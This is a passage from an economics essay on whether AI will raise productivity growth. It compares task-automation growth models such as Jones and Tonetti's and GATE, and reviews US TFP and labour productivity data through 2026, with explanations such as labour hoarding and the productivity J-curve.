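In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) start from the past instead. They model output as the product of many tasks that are gross complements. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. Both cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. TFP rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do.

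Let g_M be the growth of machines' productivity at the tasks they do, g_P the growth of people's productivity at theirs, and g_Z productivity growth from all other sources. TFP growth is then

g_A = (g_Z + g_P) + α·(g_M − g_P)

In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share of income, α, averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that g_Z + g_P was at most −0.1% and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. These numbers fit the equation, since −0.1 + 0.35·3.6 is about 1.2. They calculate that 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did, and the remaining tasks would have held back output.

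These estimates depend heavily on how quickly firms automated tasks, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates, a measurement they call "heroic". By this measure, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, and firms automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in an average year. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that improving machines drove TFP growth.

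Jones and Tonetti have better evidence that tasks are complements. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of private-sector income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based on a review of studies of capital and labour.

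At that elasticity, even unlimited automation of some tasks has modest effects. Suppose AI could do tasks that account for a share s of GDP, without limit and at no cost. Output would then rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20%.

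For their forecasts, they add research that becomes more productive as automation advances. In the slow case, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the fast case, they improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they gained 9.5 points a year on people. The March 2026 draft gives these results:

| | Slow case | Fast case |
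|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its earlier trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task |

Newer simulations show faster growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk that May, Jones (2026) raised the 13% to 15%, and growth in the fast case now reaches 13% by 2040. Growth in that case must pass 30%, Davidson's threshold, before income becomes infinite, which is the only outcome Jones and Tonetti call "explosive." If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

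The fast case is extreme even at the start, when growth is already twice the historical average. In the slow case, whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. The equations imply growth of 19% a year in the very long run, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that people alive today would hardly notice.

The numbers also changed considerably between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and projected income 19% above trend in 2060. By July the elasticity was 0.2, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's critique of the model. The blogger expects robots to be capable of general physical work around 2030, so that people would no longer be the weak links and growth would reach at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti instead expect people to keep some tasks for decades,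 such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a patient with dementia at night. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain little evidence about recent AI. But the blogger's date for capable robots is also a forecast, and much of the case for it is based on extrapolation from AI's progress on cognitive tests.

### Why the forecasts differ

| Model | Tasks that AI or other machines take over | Response of capital and research | Elasticity between tasks | Result |
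|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% in ten years | Some extra capital, no effect on research | Not needed for small changes | 0.07 points of TFP growth a year |
| GATE, default | About 30% when growth passes 20% | Both respond, with 24% of world output going to AI at the start | 0.61 | 23% output growth in 2027 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year, then rising | Both grow with output, at fixed shares of it | 0.3 | 2.5% output growth in 2075 |
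| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | About 4% of remaining human tasks a year, then rising | Both grow with output, at fixed shares of it | 0.3 | 10–13% output growth in 2040 |

Over ten years, the share of tasks that AI affects matters most to the predictions. It accounts for most of the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, which use the same formula and ignore any effect of AI on research. It also distinguishes Jones and Tonetti's two cases, which have the same elasticity and investment rules.

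How capital and research respond to AI determines whether it raises output once or keeps raising output's growth rate. GATE's planner can invest a quarter of world output in AI as soon as that looks worthwhile. In Jones and Tonetti's model, total investment in capital stays at 20% of GDP, so investment grows only as fast as the economy. This difference alone would make growth accelerate sooner in GATE.

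To isolate the effect of substitutability, suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which accounts for a third of GDP, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. The first column of results uses Jones and Tonetti's formula, in which the displaced workers produce nothing. In the second column, they move to the remaining human tasks, doubling the number of workers there.

| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in GDP if displaced workers stay idle | Rise in GDP if they move to other tasks |
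|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 19% | 48% |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 87% | 154% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 368% |

The same advance in AI can therefore either raise GDP by a fifth or more than double it, depending on the elasticity and on what displaced workers do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to such bottlenecks. The elasticity stops mattering only if machines can do every task. Past automation cannot show when that will happen, because people still did some of the work in every period that Jones and Tonetti studied.

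## Whether AI shows up in measured productivity

American workers' output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than in the two decades before. Most of the improvement has come from extra capital per hour and from firms working people and equipment harder, though some commentators credit AI. TFP has grown only slightly faster than before, and utilization-adjusted TFP fell in the first half of 2026.

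### How economists adjust TFP for utilization

Suppose a factory's orders rise and its managers respond by running the machines into the evening and asking staff to work faster. Statisticians count the same machines and almost the same hours, so measured TFP rises although nobody has found a better way to make anything. The economist John Fernald designed a quarterly series, published by the San Francisco Fed, to remove this effect. It subtracts the growth of utilization, U, which combines workers' effort with the length of time that firms run their capital each week:

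adjusted g_A = g_A − g_U

Nobody observes effort directly, so Fernald uses a method that he developed with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball. They reasoned that when demand suddenly rises, a firm's employees work longer hours and work harder in each hour, and the firm keeps its machines running longer. Statisticians measure hours per worker, so changes in those hours can stand in for the unmeasured changes in effort and machine use. Suppose that in one industry a 1% rise in hours per worker usually goes with a 1.5% rise in utilization. If hours per worker then rise 0.4% above their trend, the method subtracts 0.6 percentage points from that industry's TFP growth.

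The method can go wrong when hours per worker change without a matching change in effort. If AI tools led firms to give existing staff longer hours instead of hiring, the adjustment would count part of the change as harder work and subtract too much from productivity growth. The quarterly series also leaves out corrections for market power and reallocation that the original method included.

### The US record

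The San Francisco Fed's figures for the year to mid-2026 show how much the adjustment matters. The quarterly figures are annualized growth rates, in percent.

| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.04 |
| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.10 |
| Utilization | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.42 |

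Technology probably did not get worse in early 2026. A series that swings by more than four points within a year is very noisy, and any error in estimated utilization carries over directly into adjusted TFP. An effect as small as Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year would be undetectable in these data.

Longer averages are more informative. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, used the same series to compare three periods:

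| Average annual growth (%) | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Labour productivity has grown one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than it did in 2005–2022, but utilization-adjusted TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of that increase. Capital and utilization together have contributed 1.3 points a year since 2023, nearly double their contribution in the earlier period.

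The annual TFP figures from BLS, which do not adjust for utilization, look somewhat better. TFP in private nonfarm business grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 and 1.3% from 2000 to 2007. But growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, while companies were adopting AI more widely.

Labour productivity then picked up again, growing at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The increase over the whole year was smaller, as the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* indicates. The San Francisco Fed's August update of its TFP series ends with the second quarter. Once the third quarter is added, the strong third quarter of 2025 will drop out of the four-quarter average. Even if adjusted TFP grew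 by the full 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, the average would still be about −0.1%, unless revisions change the earlier figures.

### Whether a high-growth era has begun

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) also uses a statistical model to look for a lasting change in productivity growth. The model assumes that average growth switches between a high and a low rate and stays at each for years. It uses the pattern of recent quarters to estimate the probability that the economy is now in the high-growth state. With data up to the end of 2025, that probability is 57% using labour productivity and 21% using utilization-adjusted TFP.

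The economists then tested the model on the computer boom of the 1990s. With all of today's data, it identifies the mid-1990s as a period of high growth on both measures. With data only up to 1997, the result was much less clear. Both probabilities were rising, but labour productivity gave the more optimistic signal, as it does today. Economists at the time knew even less, because the test uses figures that statisticians have since revised.

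Weak TFP therefore doesn't rule out the early stage of a boom. But the comparison uses a single episode, which the authors chose because a boom followed. Judging how encouraging the current pattern is also requires knowing how often similar patterns were not followed by a boom. Adjusted TFP fell at an annual rate of more than 2% in each of the next two quarters, so rerunning the model would probably lower the 21% figure.

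### More capital per hour, or fewer hours

Capital deepening is the simplest explanation for the gap between labour productivity and TFP. Firms are spending heavily on data centres and software, which gives each worker more capital to work with. Economists at the San Francisco Fed favour this explanation and suggest that broader efficiency gains may follow.

However, CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck, finds that capital input has been growing more slowly than in 2013–2019. At first sight this contradicts the idea that capital deepening has raised productivity. The two fit together because labour productivity depends on capital per hour, whose growth is

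g_(K/H) = g_K − g_H

where H is hours worked. Suppose capital growth slows from 3.0% to 2.7% a year while growth in hours slows from 1.7% to 0.4%. Capital per hour then grows by 2.3% a year instead of 1.3%. With the weight of 0.375 from the 2025 accounts, its contribution to labour productivity rises from about 0.5 to 0.9 points, although firms are adding machines more slowly than before.

Whether capital growth has slowed also depends on the baseline. BLS reports that capital input grew by 2.6% a year from 2019 to 2025, slightly faster than the 2.4% a year from 2007 to 2019, which includes the collapse in investment after the financial crisis. On either baseline, much of the recent capital deepening reflects weak growth in hours. In 2024, for example, hours fell by 0.1% and capital per hour grew by 2.7%.

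BLS's breakdown by type of asset shows little sign of an AI boom either, up to 2024. Information processing equipment, which includes servers, added 0.3 points to capital input growth that year, down from 0.5 in 2019. The contribution of R&D rose from 0.5 to 0.7 points over the same period. The breakdown doesn't yet cover the data-centre construction of 2025 and 2026. In the San Francisco Fed's series, capital input growth reached 3.2% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2.9% in the previous two quarters.

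For now, AI investment may be adding more to demand than to productivity. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in November 2026 that the construction boom was pushing up inflation and that productivity gains might ease prices only "in the future" (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

### The release of hoarded labour

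Luck explains the weak growth in hours differently. In 2020 and 2021, many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover. From 2022, they let this surplus shrink. If the surplus workers were adding little, output per hour would rise as they left, without any new technology.

The same process would raise measured TFP. CSIS calculates that labour input grew about 1.3 points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed. With a labour weight of 0.625, this slowdown alone adds about 0.8 points a year to measured TFP growth. CSIS finds that it can account for the entire pickup in TFP.

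Luck tested the idea by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus labour through 2021 later had the sharpest slowdown in hours growth. He also tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' hours would grow more slowly after 2022 or where productivity would accelerate through 2024. Surplus labour remained a strong predictor when he included it in a regression with each AI measure.

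This is good evidence that AI was not measurably changing productivity across whole industries by 2024. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of the more capable AI agents that firms have adopted since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* has extended the industry data to 2025, so researchers can repeat the test with another year.

The evidence for hoarding is weaker. If surveys overstated an industry's hours in 2021, that industry would appear to hoard labour and then release it. Unemployment also stayed close to 4.1% from late 2024 to mid-2026, which Li takes as a sign that the supply of workers slowed along with demand. With fewer people available to hire, firms that kept output growing may have made lasting productivity gains.

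The hoarding explanation also implies that productivity growth should return to normal when the surplus workers are gone, because firms can release them only once. Labour productivity growth did slow, from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025. But in the year to the third quarter of 2026, four years after the release supposedly began, it was still 2.1%, well above the 1.5% average of 2007–2019.

### Which industries account for the gains

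An economy-wide average could hide large effects in the industries that adopted AI first. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, examined this possibility for the Kansas City Fed. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5% a year between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s. When they ranked industries by their contribution, all of the net gain came from the top-ranked industries, which made up 36% of the economy.

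AI adoption partly matches this pattern. In an industry where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, labour productivity typically grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. Yet adoption explained less than 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though the information sector uses far more AI.

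These results are compatible with Luck's because Çakır Melek and Miller found a link between AI use and how fast an industry's productivity grows, whereas Luck looked for a link between AI use and acceleration in that growth. Industries such as software had rapid productivity growth long before generative AI, and they were also among the first to adopt it. Comparing each industry with its own past accounts for this earlier growth, and most of the apparent effect of AI then disappears. Similarly, Li compared 2024–2025 with 2006–2019 and found that, among the four sectors that use AI most, only professional services increased its contribution to national productivity growth.

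The information sector may have changed since then. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). If the sector produces about a twentieth of GDP, the extra six percentage points would add about 0.3 percentage points to national growth. But the sector includes data centres, which use a lot of expensive equipment and very few workers, so building more of them raises output per worker through capital deepening even if TFP stays the same.

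The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* cites research showing that productivity has risen in occupations where AI use has spread, but it finds no clear sign yet of a lasting rise in national productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve Board staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and conclude that its effect on national productivity is still small and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

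### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggest that an important technology might lower measured TFP at first. To use it well, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and build new processes, and national accounts mostly leave out this investment. They also often leave out the cost of training AI models.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Its sales fall by 5% while its hours stay the same, so measured TFP also falls by 5%. If the redesign is worth as much as the lost sales, the firm's true output has not changed. The next year, the five return to their old jobs and the new processes raise sales to 2% above their original level. Statisticians count the extra 2% as TFP, although it is partly a return on the earlier investment. Measured TFP therefore dips and then climbs sharply, roughly in the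 shape of a J.

For the whole economy, the size of the dip depends on how fast unrecorded investment is growing. If N is unrecorded investment, Y is recorded output and n is N's share of the two combined, recorded output growth falls short of true growth by

n·(g_N − g_Y)

Suppose unrecorded investment is 2% of total output and grows by 50% a year while recorded output grows by 2%. Measured output growth is then almost one percentage point too low. If unrecorded investment grows only as fast as recorded output, there is no shortfall, however large the investment is.

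Some firms seem to be in the dip. In an interview reported by Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), the Harvard economist Jason Furman described firms that have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not increased their output. He said most firms have not yet adopted AI on a large scale, while perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained substantially. He estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, and he expected labour productivity to grow by around 2.5% a year rather than the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

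However, the J-curve cannot explain why labour productivity has done better than TFP, because unrecorded output lowers both measures by the same amount. If large gains from AI are going unrecorded, true labour productivity must be growing considerably faster than the measured 2.5%. That is possible, but economists would need estimates of firms' spending on reorganisation to confirm it and to distinguish a dip before a boom from a technology with little effect.

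### What measured TFP could miss

Statisticians could also overlook progress in software because prices are hard to adjust for quality. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If statisticians miss the value of those features, they will understate the industry's TFP.

If AI eventually automates all work, GDP growth could slow even as the economy's productive capacity accelerates, as Trammell points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. GDP growth is an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending, and this average can fall because people may shift their spending to new goods.

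Suppose that the output of all existing goods grows by 30% a year, so GDP does too. Then someone invents a medical treatment that people value so highly that they spend 90% of their income on it, and its supply grows by 2% a year. GDP growth drops to

0.1·30 + 0.9·2 = 4.8%

If growth in the other goods doubled to 60%, GDP would still grow by only 7.8%. That is below Davidson's 30% threshold, even though people could buy rapidly growing quantities of everything they had before, plus a treatment they prefer to nearly all of it. TFP growth would also look modest, since economists calculate it from the same output figures.

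Trammell does not consider this a very strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI will more likely than not push growth above the 10% or so that East Asian economies sustained while catching up. The problem is also unlikely to explain today's figures, because no new AI product accounts for nearly that large a share of spending.

### Signs of an approaching growth explosion

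TFP could stay flat while self-reproducing machines drive explosive growth, so economists also need to watch other indicators. Several are among the seven tests William Nordhaus published in 2021, most of which were negative at the time. He asked, among other things, whether TFP growth was accelerating, whether capital's share of income was rising and whether capital was growing ever faster relative to output. If machines could easily replace people, firms would keep buying more of them as they became cheaper, and all three should eventually happen.

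The BLS figures make it possible to check two of these signs with data up to 2025:

| Average annual growth, private nonfarm business (%) | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Output | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Capital input | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Capital input minus output | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

TFP growth has recovered since the 2010s but remains below its rate in the early 2000s. Capital grew faster than output in the 1990s, and that gap has since disappeared. Both are growing more slowly than in the 1990s, so there is no sign in the data of explosive growth with flat TFP either.

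These tests are better at ruling out a gradual approach to explosive growth than a sudden one. In GATE, growth jumps within a few years once AI can do enough tasks, and figures from the years before the jump would show little sign of it. The BLS averages also mostly cover years when few firms used generative AI.
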